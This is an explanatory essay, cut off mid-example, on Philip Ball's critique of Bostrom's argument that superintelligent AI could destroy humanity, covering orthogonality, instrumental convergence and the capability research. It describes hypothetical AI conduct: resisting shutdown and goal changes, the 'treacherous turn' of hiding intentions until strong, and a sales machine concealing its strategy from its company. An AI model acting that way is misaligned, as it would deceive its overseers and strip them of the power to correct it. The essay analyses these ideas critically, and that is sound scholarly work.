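# Philip Ball on superintelligence and the argument that AI could destroy humanity

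## Philip Ball and the argument he is answering

Philip Ball is a British science writer who disputes the argument that a machine far more intelligent than people could wipe out humanity. He studied chemistry at Oxford, took a doctorate in physics at Bristol, worked for many years as an editor at the journal *Nature*, and now writes freelance. Physics World, a magazine he contributes to, credits him with more than 30 books on science and its relationship with the wider culture. They include *Critical Mass* (2004), on applying mathematical models to social and economic life, and *Beyond Weird* (2018), on quantum physics. The most relevant to machine intelligence is *The Book of Minds* (2022), in which he considers human minds alongside those of animals, machines and imagined aliens. He has returned to the subject in essays for Prospect, Nautilus, The New World and Marginalia.

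The best-known version of the argument Ball is answering is in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. Bostrom had been working towards it for more than a decade. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than even the most gifted people at almost everything, from creative work in science to social skills and general wisdom. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. The scientific community achieves things no individual could, but it does not qualify either because it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with it. Bostrom regards a superintelligent machine as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent,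 drastic loss of humanity's future.

Cut down to essentials, the argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence can rise far above the human level, perhaps quickly, through an intelligence explosion.
2. High intelligence does not bring good goals with it (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Most goals lead a capable agent to protect itself and gather resources (instrumental convergence).
4. A goal that its makers state slightly wrongly therefore ends in catastrophe.

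### Step 1: the intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the first step in 1965, long before Bostrom's book. The neuroscientist Christof Koch quotes the passage in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (Scientific American, 2015), his review of the book. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine would design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Steps 2 to 4 give reasons not to count on that condition being met.

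In Bostrom's account, the process could begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, or even with something less capable. The philosopher Nicholas Agar quotes a passage from Bostrom's book in which the first system might be "perhaps sub-human in most respects" so long as it has a talent for coding and AI research. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) accepts this starting point but objects to a later step in the argument.

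How fast would it go? Bostrom's answer is a ratio, which Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, summarises in a review of the book. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"):

rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

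At first the effort comes from human developers. Past what Bostrom calls the crossover point, most of it comes from the system itself, so the effort grows as the system becomes more intelligent. Suppose the effort is then proportional to the system's intelligence. If the difficulty stays level, growth is exponential. If the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is steady. If it rises faster than that, progress slows even though the system keeps getting better at research. Good's loop therefore does not guarantee an explosion, because the outcome depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Brundage judges that the book's analogies and arguments make a rapid explosion plausible but do not settle the matter.

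In the 2003 paper, Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. He is more cautious in the book, where he could not exclude a slow takeoff but thought a fast or moderate one deserved serious attention. He argues that machines have room to improve because engineers can copy software, edit it and give it more memory and processing power, which they can't easily do with a brain. He also borrows a comparison from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. This comparison depends on a single scale of intelligence that extends above Einstein, which is the first thing Ball disputes.

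Speed matters because a project that got far enough ahead could impose its goals on the whole world before anyone caught up. Several early readers doubted this. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, replied that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks through many separate skills. Since there is no single place to improve it, Hanson saw no plausible way for one project to get so far ahead of everyone else. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that AI research might hit a wall of growing complexity, and that human intelligence may face the same limit. He noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. He added that nobody knew enough to offer more than informed guesses. These exchanges date from 2014 and 2015, and Bengio has since become prominent for warning of AI's dangers.

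### Step 2: the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more intelligent machines need not be kinder. If they reliably were, even a very fast intelligence explosion would be harmless. He claims that an agent could in principle have nearly any combination of intelligence and final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake. He allows a few exceptions, since a very simple system might not have the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

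Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Someone with that skill can use it for any end. A natural objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is right and then want to do it. Bostrom first replies with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. But he does not want the thesis to depend on Hume's view, so he adds that an agent might grasp the moral facts and still have another desire strong enough to override them, or that great intelligence might not bring the relevant beliefs.

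Bostrom also uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Bostrom is therefore happy to let philosophers define "rational" to include a sense of what is worth caring about, because a machine could lack that sense and still be very powerful.

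This establishes only a possibility, and Bostrom claims no more for the thesis itself. He notes in a footnote that it does not make any particular goal easy to build in. Elsewhere in the paper he goes further and suggests that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to make than one with human-like values. That is a prediction about engineering, which reasoning about possible minds cannot confirm. Step 4 needs something like this prediction, because if human-like values were easy to build in, the mere possibility of sand-counters would be little cause for worry.

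### Step 3: instrumental convergence

Bostrom thinks we can partly predict what a superintelligence would do even if it could want almost anything, because some intermediate aims are useful for nearly every final goal. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists, so it has a reason to avoid destruction even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its final goals, since its later self would then no longer work toward the present ones. For software, Bostrom considers preserving goals more basic than survival, because a program might accept deletion if a copy with the same goals carried on. Better reasoning and technology also help with most projects, as do matter, energy and computing power, of which a sufficiently advanced agent can always use more.

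Bostrom's argument does not assume that the machine would lust for power. The psychologist Steven Pinker thought it did, in a passage that Katja Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 12* (2014), her notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book. Pinker accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and pointed out that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom agrees with the second point, which is roughly step 2 of the argument. He answers the first by comparing the machine to people filling in their tax returns. They have no drive to do it, but most do, because failing to would interfere with nearly everything else they want. The machine would likewise acquire resources because they would help it achieve its other goals.

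Bostrom qualifies this step. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of others. One that can't easily turn raw matter into something useful may find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort. Bostrom also concedes that if several superintelligences of similar power exist, strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways nobody yet fully understands. His most alarming version, in which the machine's infrastructure spreads through space without limit, concerns a "singleton", a superintelligence with no serious rival. The strong form of step 3 therefore depends on the fast, one-sided takeoff of step 1.

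### Step 4: from a small mistake to catastrophe

Bostrom calls this mistake perverse instantiation, which means fulfilling the letter of a goal in a way its author would hate. Agar repeats two of the book's examples. A superintelligence told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into constant beaming smiles, and one told to make them happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. According to Grace's notes, Bostrom argues that a machine this clever would know what its programmers had meant, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what they had in mind when they wrote the goal down.

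Testing might not expose the problem either. In a passage of the book reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can best do this by being charming, answering questions well and earning money, and it gets better at all three as it improves. Then it works out that electrodes would make the sponsor happy more reliably. If it is too weak to get away with using them, it hides the idea until it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, and it means that a long record of good behaviour could be poor evidence of good goals.

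The most famous illustration is the paperclip machine, which Bostrom described in 2003. A well-meaning team makes an error in designing a machine's goals, and the machine ends up with one supreme aim, to make as many paperclips as possible. Under step 1, it becomes much better than people at planning and engineering. Under step 2, that improvement doesn't lead it to find paperclips pointless. Under step 3, it resists attempts to rewrite its goal and collects metal, energy and factories. If it is powerful enough, it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. People are in its way because, as Bostrom remarks in the 2012 paper, they might be a threat to it and they "certainly constitute physical resources".

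Limiting the number of paperclips does not obviously help. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32. Once it has made them, it might be 99.99 per cent sure that it has counted correctly and that all 32 meet the specification. Another inspection would raise that figure slightly. If the machine values only the paperclips, and inspecting them sacrifices nothing it values, it does better to keep inspecting, with more and more equipment, than to stop.

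The example depends heavily on the conditions in that last sentence. Grace's notes list kinds of preference that would weaken the incentive to invest endlessly, including an aversion to risk, a short time horizon and goals that need few resources. The example is most convincing for a machine that maximises a single quantity and has no other goals. Bostrom recommended something close to that design in 2003. He reasoned that a machine with one clearly identified top goal would keep it, so a machine that began friendly would stay friendly. He concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could help with other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology.

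By 2014 Bostrom was calling existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. Agar replies that the thought experiments show only that people could probably do little to stop a superintelligence that set out to eliminate humanity, not that progress in AI is likely to produce one. He expects machines to acquire the ability to act in the world gradually, with time for correction. Bostrom has to draw on both steps 1 and 3 to answer him, arguing that there may be no time for correction and that a machine could have reason to remove people even if nobody had given it a hostile goal.

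All of this assumes that somebody specifies a goal and gets it wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) drop that assumption in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AI systems by training them, that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, and that no one can yet control what it ends up wanting. They conclude that a superintelligence made with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds this argument vivid but unproven, because nobody knows how hard it is to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users actually want (alignment), whether a misaligned machine would win, or what will happen before anyone builds one.

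### Ball's writings on the subject

- **March 2020.** In *Android dreams*, for Prospect, Ball reviews *Rebooting AI* by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis and *Artificial Intelligence* by Melanie Mitchell. He argues that people still misunderstand Alan Turing's "imitation game" of 1950, which was a hypothetical scenario for considering whether a machine can think and never a practical test for telling machines from humans.
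- **December 2021.** "How dangerous is AI?", on the risks of the technology.
- **2022.** *The Book of Minds*, on the space of possible minds, the idea that minds differ along several dimensions and so do not line up from less to more.
- **2023.** "Can machines think?", on the old question in its title.
- **December 2024.** "AI Is the Black Mirror", on AI as a mirror of humanity.
- **September to November 2026.** Essays in Prospect and The New World, on predictions of an AI apocalypse and on AI's advances in mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers.

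## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can be scaled up

Ball thinks that minds differ in too many ways to be ranked on a single scale from the village idiot through Einstein to a superintelligence. If he is right, "far more intelligent than Einstein" may not mean anything definite. But the first step of the extinction argument may not require such a scale.

### The space of possible minds

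Ball's picture of minds comes from the computer scientist Aaron Sloman, who published "The structure of the space of possible minds" in 1984. Sloman noted that adults differ from infants, people from chimpanzees and mice, and all of them from machines. According to Ball's summary of *The Book of Minds* for the Next Big Idea Club, Sloman placed minds in a space with many dimensions rather than along a line that measures something like intelligence. In Edge's *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who has used the same idea, also credits Sloman with the phrase.

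Nobody yet knows the dimensions along which minds differ, but Ball offers some guesses. They might include intelligence, in the narrow sense of how much information a mind processes to turn a stimulus into a response, and experience, meaning how much inner life it has. Memory and purpose are also candidates, and TechTalks' *Do machines have minds?* (2022), a review that quotes the book at length, adds agency. A baby ranks lower than an adult on intelligence but no lower on experience. Human minds cluster together, with chimpanzees perhaps nearby and birds and octopuses further away. Ball also suspects that intelligence is not "a single thing", since some people have great spatial awareness while others are brilliant at mathematics or good with people.

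Ball defines a mind by experience rather than ability. He writes, borrowing from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that an entity has a mind only if there is "something it is like to be that entity". He treats this as a matter of degree, and would rather ask which qualities of mind a thing has, and how much of each, than whether it has a mind.

Ball wrote in his 2022 book that "every robot and computer ever built (on this planet) is mindless". He admitted some unease that he might be repeating the prejudice against animal minds that he deplores elsewhere in the book. He also accepted that something mindlike could arise in electronic hardware, and suggested thinking of today's systems as "proto-minds" and studying them in cognitive terms without giving them moral standing.

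In *All manner of mind*, a review for *Metascience*, Francescotti (2023) objects that the differences Ball describes between brains and computers do not show that computers are mindless. He also questions Ball's definition of mind, because memory, planning and intelligence could arguably all occur in something that feels nothing. This second criticism matters more for the extinction argument, because a machine could have the planning skill that Bostrom calls intelligence even without a mind in Ball's sense. Ball partly grants this when he says that, on the information-processing measure, computers "have plenty of intelligence".

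The reviewer Jon Turney, in The Arts Desk's *Philip Ball*, doubted the map for a different reason, that it depends on the only kind of mind we know well trying to describe itself. Without agreed dimensions or a way to measure them, the map can't show where any machine sits. The map is still a good reason not to assume that minds can be ranked on a single scale.

### What "general" intelligence would mean

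Ball applied this thinking to AI in *How dangerous is AI?* (Prospect, 2021), his response to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's BBC Reith Lectures that year. Russell had described general-purpose AI as a system that can quickly learn to do well across the full range of human tasks, with all of humanity's knowledge and skills "and more besides". Ball replied that it isn't clear what "general-purpose intelligence" means. He warned against imagining cognition as "a series of modules and capabilities we can add or omit at will", since no known mind is like that. He suggested that a machine with all our abilities might have to replicate the whole human mind, including feeling, empathy and perhaps consciousness. He also asked why anyone would want all those abilities in one machine when separate tools could do the jobs Russell listed.

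This is in some tension with the map. If experience and intelligence are separate dimensions, a mind could seemingly be high on one and at zero on the other, but perhaps not if abilities come as a package. The two ideas are compatible only if no possible mind could occupy some parts of the space. Ball leaves this open, but he leans towards one such empty region. In the unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 315* he said that a mind "just computing in some abstract space" can't be expected to develop the capabilities of the human mind, which evolved in and for a body.

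Events since then have supported one half of the 2021 passage and counted against the other. Companies built large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by training single networks on huge amounts of text, rather than by adding modules for translation, coding and arithmetic. Many abilities emerged together, which fits Ball's view that cognition is not assembled from separate parts. But these systems had no bodies, and nobody had to give them feelings first.

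A more specific prediction fared worse. In his summary of the 2022 book, Ball wrote that common sense would not appear in AI "if we make the circuits bigger", and that people would have to put it in by hand. A year later, in "Can machines think?", an essay on language models for Prospect, he discussed the sentence "Alice visited her mother because she was ill". A reader knows that "she" is the mother because people visit sick relatives and seldom visit others when they are sick themselves. AI had long failed on such sentences, but Ball acknowledged that the new models "seem pretty good" at them.

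Ball did not conclude that the models understand. He argued that a model with billions of adjustable parameters may find statistical shortcuts to the right answer that bypass anything like human reasoning and are hard to spot. He compared this to a modern laptop programmed to behave exactly like a 1980s Atari, although the two run entirely different software. This is a fair warning against inferring how a machine reaches its answers from the answers themselves. It is weaker as a reply to Bostrom, whose argument concerns what a machine can bring about. Shortcuts would make a machine less dangerous only if they failed when it needed them, which people have to test case by case.

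In the 2023 essay, Ball mainly argued that the human mind should stop being "the measure of AI". He found "prejudicial anthropocentrism" in the idea of AGI, if AGI means having all the capabilities of a human mind. Evolution gave people a somewhat arbitrary collection of abilities that suited their way of life, and he saw no reason for machines to converge on the same collection as they grow more powerful. He took up a suggestion by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell and the complexity theorist David Krakauer that language models might be on the way to a new, nonhuman form of understanding. He saw a risk that people would misuse such an intelligence by mistaking it for something humanlike in form and motive.

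Bostrom agrees with much of this, including that AI will not resemble a human mind. In *The Superintelligent Will* he also pictures a space of all possible minds, with human minds as one small cluster in it, and he uses the picture to argue that a machine's goals could be utterly unlike ours. Ball's objection counts against the view that AI will pass through a humanlike stage as it becomes more capable, but a machine could skip that stage and still become very capable.

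In 2024 Ball interviewed Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh and former AI ethicist at Google, about AGI for Nautilus. Ball said that anyone who claims AGI is close must "redefine human intelligence as a subset of what we do". Vallor called the redefinition a deliberate strategy to distract from how far away AGI is. She said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had "moved the goalposts" to a machine that can do all the economically valuable tasks people do. On that definition, she said, AGI could be "as mindless as a toaster" if it got your job done.

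Ball questioned Vallor's view, suggesting that AI has features we could count as aspects of mind, such as memory and learning. He added that OpenAI's o1 model was said to work through chains of reasoning, and that Mitchell and Krakauer thought these systems might be minds of an unfamiliar kind. Vallor was "quite skeptical". She doesn't rule out machine minds in future but thinks present systems only reflect human intelligence, as a mirror reflects a face. They agreed most closely on a different worry, that comparing brains with chatbots gives people a diminished idea of themselves. Ball has kept to this position. In June 2026, in the synopsis of a talk, *The Space of Possible Minds*, he warned that too narrow a view of minds risks both anthropomorphising AI and treating human thought as a mere algorithm.

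Vallor may be right about the word "AGI", but that doesn't make the machine she describes any safer. Economically valuable work includes writing software, designing chips and doing AI research. Good's loop of self-improvement requires these tasks, and a machine that could do them would be enough to start it, even if it could do nothing else.

### A mind that is better at everything

Suppose we score minds out of ten on two abilities, engineering and persuasion. Mind A scores 9 for engineering and 3 for persuasion, and mind B scores 4 and 8. Ball's objection implies that neither is simply more intelligent. If both abilities count equally, A and B tie at 12, and any other result depends on how much weight we give each ability.

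Suppose a third mind, C, scores (10, 9). C beats both A and B at engineering and at persuasion, so it ranks higher however we weight the two abilities. Because ability has many dimensions, we can't rank all minds completely, but one mind can still be better than another in every respect. Bostrom's 2003 definition of superintelligence requires superiority in practically every field, not a higher total.

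The argument may not even need C to beat A and B on every ability. If A and B scored 6 on a third ability, sensing the Earth's magnetic field as some birds do, and C scored zero, C would be no less of a threat. Bostrom's first step depends on superiority in the abilities that give power over events, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. A machine could have those and remain far below a baby on the dimension of experience.

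Ball's objection still applies to another part of Bostrom's argument. Bostrom's loop can begin with a machine that is good at coding and AI research and poor at most other things. If abilities are separate, a machine that improves its own engineering moves from (9, 3) to (10, 3) in engineering and persuasion, and gets no better at persuasion. A defender of Bostrom could answer that a good enough engineer can build a good persuader, much as people who can't fly build aeroplanes. Whether this is right depends on how far progress in one ability brings progress in others, which researchers have begun to measure.

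### Whether abilities rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a common factor, *g*, for general intelligence. Researchers now look for such a factor by taking scores on a set of tests and finding the single weighted combination that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. If it captured 100 per cent, we could work out all of a person's scores from one number. For people, it typically captures 40 to 60 per cent.

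Krakauer, whose suggestion about nonhuman understanding Ball had quoted in 2023, applied this method to AI in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). He used language models in place of people, and standard AI tests, called benchmarks, in place of mental tests. Only 19 of his 39 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. Among those 19, one factor captured 90 per cent of the variation. Krakauer cites an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which one factor captured about 66 per cent. Burnell and colleagues instead found three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, so even those two tend to rise together.

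The research group Epoch AI reports a similar pattern. Across pairs of benchmarks drawn from a set of 17, the median correlation between model rankings was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch uses this agreement to justify its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into what it describes as a single "general capability" scale.

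These figures somewhat overstate the evidence for a single scale. In a group containing both five-year-olds and adults, nearly any two tests would correlate strongly, because the adults would do better at everything. Epoch itself points out in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that the same problem arises when AI models from different years are grouped together. Krakauer therefore divided the models by period and used four benchmarks. The leading factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among seven from the following months, and 64 per cent among four released from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. The decline suggests growing specialisation, though with only four models chance alone can produce a figure of this size, and Krakauer says that the data cannot confirm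 a second factor.

Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a fainter sign of specialisation. Besides the large general component, its analyst found a second of borderline statistical significance, and summed it up as being good at agentic tasks (those in which a model acts over many steps) but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. "Claudiness" refers to Anthropic's Claude models.

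A common factor would not prove that models contain a single thing called intelligence. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern from a cause that explains it, and psychologists have known for a century that the pattern can arise when tests draw on overlapping sets of separate skills. Hanson could therefore accept all these numbers and still maintain that no single part of a mind can be improved to make it better at everything. But the pattern may be enough for Bostrom's argument. If the methods that make a model better at coding usually make it better at science and general knowledge too, its makers can improve it broadly without finding such a part.

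A single scale of intelligence is harder to defend when it is used to measure a rate of growth. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares Epoch's index to IQ. The step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because modelling assumptions fix the size of the intervals. This is a problem for Bostrom's equation, because stretching the scale can turn steady growth in intelligence into exponential growth, or the reverse. The equation works better for things people can count, such as the cost of training a model to a given standard or the time a research task takes. Ball's doubt about a single quantity is strongest here, and it undermines claims that intelligence will keep doubling. It does not rule out a machine overtaking people at many tasks in a short time.

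All these studies compare models with one another. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to put people on the same scale as models, but concedes that a single axis for both is "arguably quite objectionable", because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. It therefore proposes a version of the index with four axes.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) gives evidence both for and against treating intelligence as one quantity. The researchers found a general factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. Eleven human volunteers averaged 0.90 out of 1 without a record of their earlier moves and 0.98 with one. The models always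 had the record, but several scored near zero on the hard version when the boxes appeared only as an image. GPT-5 averaged 0.63 on images and 0.99 once the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of the easy image version, and its scores varied widely.

People found remembering hard, while models struggled to use information already in front of them. This is what we would expect from minds of different kinds on Ball's map. But when the tests were given as text, the best models matched or beat the human range on all three, so the gap was mostly in vision. The models also date from 2025, and stronger ones have followed. Uneven abilities limit what a machine can do at a given moment, but they give people lasting protection only if the machine stays weak at abilities that matter.

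### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 AI reached a new high in one of these abilities. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on the 20th that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI system, Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the prime numbers stay close to their expected distribution. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical reasoning step by step. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the organisations responsible for Lean announced on the 21st that the proof had passed their checks.

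In *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived* (2026), an essay for Marginalia, Ball called the proof "truly a milestone event", and not only in the history of mathematics. He found mathematicians' shock and awe understandable but thought some of their hyperbole overblown. The statement that producing proofs is "only part of mathematics" comes from the introduction above the essay, which describes Ball in the third person and may have been written by an editor.

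Ball had made a related point on 11 November, after OpenAI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis but before the full proof. In *Will AI kill off the mathematician?* (2026), his column for The New World about a Royal Society meeting, he wrote that mathematicians were coming to value "not proof-generation, but sense-making". People can be confident that a proof is correct without knowing why it works, and OpenAI had made no real attempt to explain its results. Ball expected people who can explain and interpret such proofs to be in most demand "for now", and left open whether that would change.

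Yates draws a stronger conclusion from the event. He expects people to look back on it as the moment it became clear that AI had "overtaken humans" in what may be the hardest kind of thinking they do. He compares it to Move 37, the unexpected move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He and Ball largely agree about what the event means for the profession, since Yates also suspects that producing mathematics may no longer be the bottleneck. But Yates also claims that AI is ahead of humans, and the record on finding proofs now supports him. Ball emphasizes understanding as work that remains for people, but he does not show that machines will be unable to do it.

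It is less clear how much the proof reveals about other abilities. Ball wrote in 2022 that AI finds easy what we find hard, and vice versa. His column gives a reason why AI might master mathematics early: mathematical statements are provably true or false under rules "as rigid as those of chess". A system can therefore make an attempt, learn for certain whether it worked and try again, which is much harder in politics or persuasion. AI research falls in between. An engineer can measure within days or weeks whether a new training method has lowered a model's error, but it is harder to measure whether the model is wiser or safer. The Riemann proof is therefore better evidence that machines could speed up AI research, as Good's loop requires, than that they would gain every other ability that gives power.

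## Whether a superintelligent machine would pursue the wrong goal

A machine that surpasses people in science, engineering and persuasion endangers them only if it uses those abilities for something they would not want. Ball addressed this part of the argument in his December 2021 Prospect essay on Stuart Russell's Reith Lectures. He asked whether a machine that pursued bad ends on a grand scale would deserve the name "superintelligence", though he did not deny that machines could pursue such ends.

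### From IVF to paperclips

Ball starts with a modest example from Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist who heads the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin. If a company asks a machine to sell more IVF services, the machine might learn that it can raise sales by encouraging people to put off having children, since more of them will then need IVF. Rahwan told Ball that it would take "a very villainous human" to think of this, and that the people building the system wouldn't even know.

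The machine in this example needs only a sales target, some influence over what people read, and feedback on what works. It doesn't have to want to deceive anyone or plan for its own survival. This makes the example more believable than the paperclip machine, which Ball goes on to describe as Bostrom's illustration of perverse instantiation. It is also less alarming, because a company that noticed the problem could change the target, whereas Bostrom's scenario requires a machine that can stop people from changing its goal.

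The two examples can also go wrong for different reasons. In the essay, Ball mostly blames ignorance. Machine learning produces good answers in a way nobody can inspect, and it occasionally produces an absurd answer because the system lacks common sense. If ignorance were the whole problem, a more intelligent machine would be safer, since it would know what people meant. Bostrom thinks the machine would know what people meant and carry on regardless. Accounts of his view sometimes blur this difference. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reports him as warning of a powerful nonhuman agent that "lacks common sense", which sounds like something more intelligence would fix.

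Ball agreed with Russell that the immediate dangers come from much less capable machines. His examples include courts that use AI to propose legal judgments, very fast automated trading, and weapons that select and attack people without human supervision. The weapons present a different problem from the IVF machine, because a weapon that kills exactly the people its owner wants dead is working as intended.

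### Pinker's two premises

Ball then quotes Steven Pinker, who thinks stories like the paperclip machine rest on two absurd premises. The first is that people could be gifted enough to design an all-knowing, all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The second is that the AI could be brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains but stupid enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

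Ball calls this a good point, "not so much because Pinker is right" but because it forces people to ask what they mean by intelligence. If superintelligence doesn't include the ability to attune to the wants and needs of beings like us, he writes, "is it really so smart after all?" He turns Pinker's second premise into a question but doesn't adopt Pinker's conclusion that the danger is illogical. He doesn't discuss the premise about testing.

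The difficulty is that "attune" can mean just detecting what someone wants, or also being moved by it, as a good friend is. A good confidence trickster is attuned to victims only in the first sense, and uses that knowledge to rob them.

Suppose the IVF machine understands people perfectly, and its only goal is to sell as many treatments as possible. It predicts that many couples who delay will regret it, and that both the couples and the company would object if they knew what it was doing. It ranks its options by how many treatments each would sell, so the couples' regret affects the ranking only if it affects sales. Its understanding of people would help it write more persuasive advertisements and hide its strategy from the company, but would not give it a reason to stop.

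The company's mistake in this story was its choice of goal, not an elementary misunderstanding, and the machine may understand that mistake better than the company does. The story illustrates the orthogonality thesis, which holds as long as "intelligence" means skill at reaching goals.

Pinker himself has defined intelligence in roughly that way. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017), a reply to the sceptic Michael Shermer, quotes a version of Pinker's complaint about alpha-male psychology that defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and adds that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself". Pinker meant to reassure people that a clever machine need not want to dominate them, but if goals are extraneous to intelligence, it need not care about them either. Torres compares such a machine to builders who destroy an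 ant colony to make room for houses. The builders don't hate the ants, and knowing more about ants would not necessarily make them build elsewhere.

According to Ball, Russell answers that putting the wrong objective into a superintelligent machine creates "a conflict that we are bound to lose". A post on superintelligence from Oxford University Press, which published Bostrom's book, divides the problem into identifying a final goal that would truly benefit people and working out how to build a machine that has it. A machine that understands people might help identify the goal, but that understanding does not give the machine the goal.

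### If intelligence includes caring

Ball could reply that intelligence involves more than skill at reaching goals. Bostrom's own 2003 definition of superintelligence gives him some support, since it includes general wisdom and social skills. If wisdom requires some concern for others, the paperclip machine is not superintelligent. But Bostrom's reply about the word "rational" applies here too, because a machine that doesn't meet the definition could still be very powerful.

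A stronger version of Ball's point concerns what is possible rather than what words mean. It builds on his suggestion that human abilities might come as a package with empathy. If nothing could become a superb planner without coming to care about people, no machine would be both highly skilled and indifferent to us. The science writer Michael Chorost makes a similar claim, that an AI without feelings could not want anything. Torres answers him with a question from the researcher Olle Häggström, who asks whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to strike its target. The missile shows that a machine can pursue a target without feelings, but not that a machine could plan a war without them. Ball's suggestion therefore remains open, though he gives no evidence for it.

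In *The Book of Minds*, Ball argues that people evolved with innate goals, whereas machines have only the tasks we build them to perform. He infers that "meaning exists for us and not for machines". Francescotti finds this insufficiently supported. Even if Ball is right, it offers little protection, because a machine can do harm without its goal meaning anything to it, as a missile does.

In a passage from the book that TechTalks quotes, Ball also complains that discussion of AI's perils "has been distorted by our insistence on giving machines" minds like ours. This is a fair criticism of anyone who fears a vengeful or power-hungry robot, but it also counts against the question Ball took from Pinker. In people, cleverness usually comes with at least some sympathy for others, and anyone who expects the same of a machine is imagining it with a mind like ours.

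His point is still partly useful. In 2017, Torres imagined a self-driving car with the goal of getting its passenger to the airport as fast as possible. Its makers would have to add that it must not run anyone over, make the passenger sick or cut across farm fields, and they could never be sure that the list was complete. A present-day language model can work out most of those conditions from the request itself. Attunement in this sense, detecting what people want, does not make a machine safe, but if its makers can also get it to aim at what it detects, they may not need to write down everything people value.

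### Russell's three principles

Russell's proposal is of this kind. He would build machines on three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them, ultimately, from how people behave.

According to the BBC's *AI* (2021), the programme page for one of the lectures, Russell argued that such machines would be cautious, defer to people and be willing to be switched off. This behaviour comes mainly from the second principle, that the machine is unsure what its owner wants. A paperclip machine has a reason to resist being switched off, but an unsure machine can treat its owner's attempt to switch it off as information about what the owner wants.

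Suppose a household machine is considering whether to throw out a box of old letters. If the owner wants the space, throwing them out is worth 10 points. If the owner treasures them, it costs 20. The machine thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the owner wants the space. Its options, in average points, are:

- throw the letters out at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- do nothing: 0
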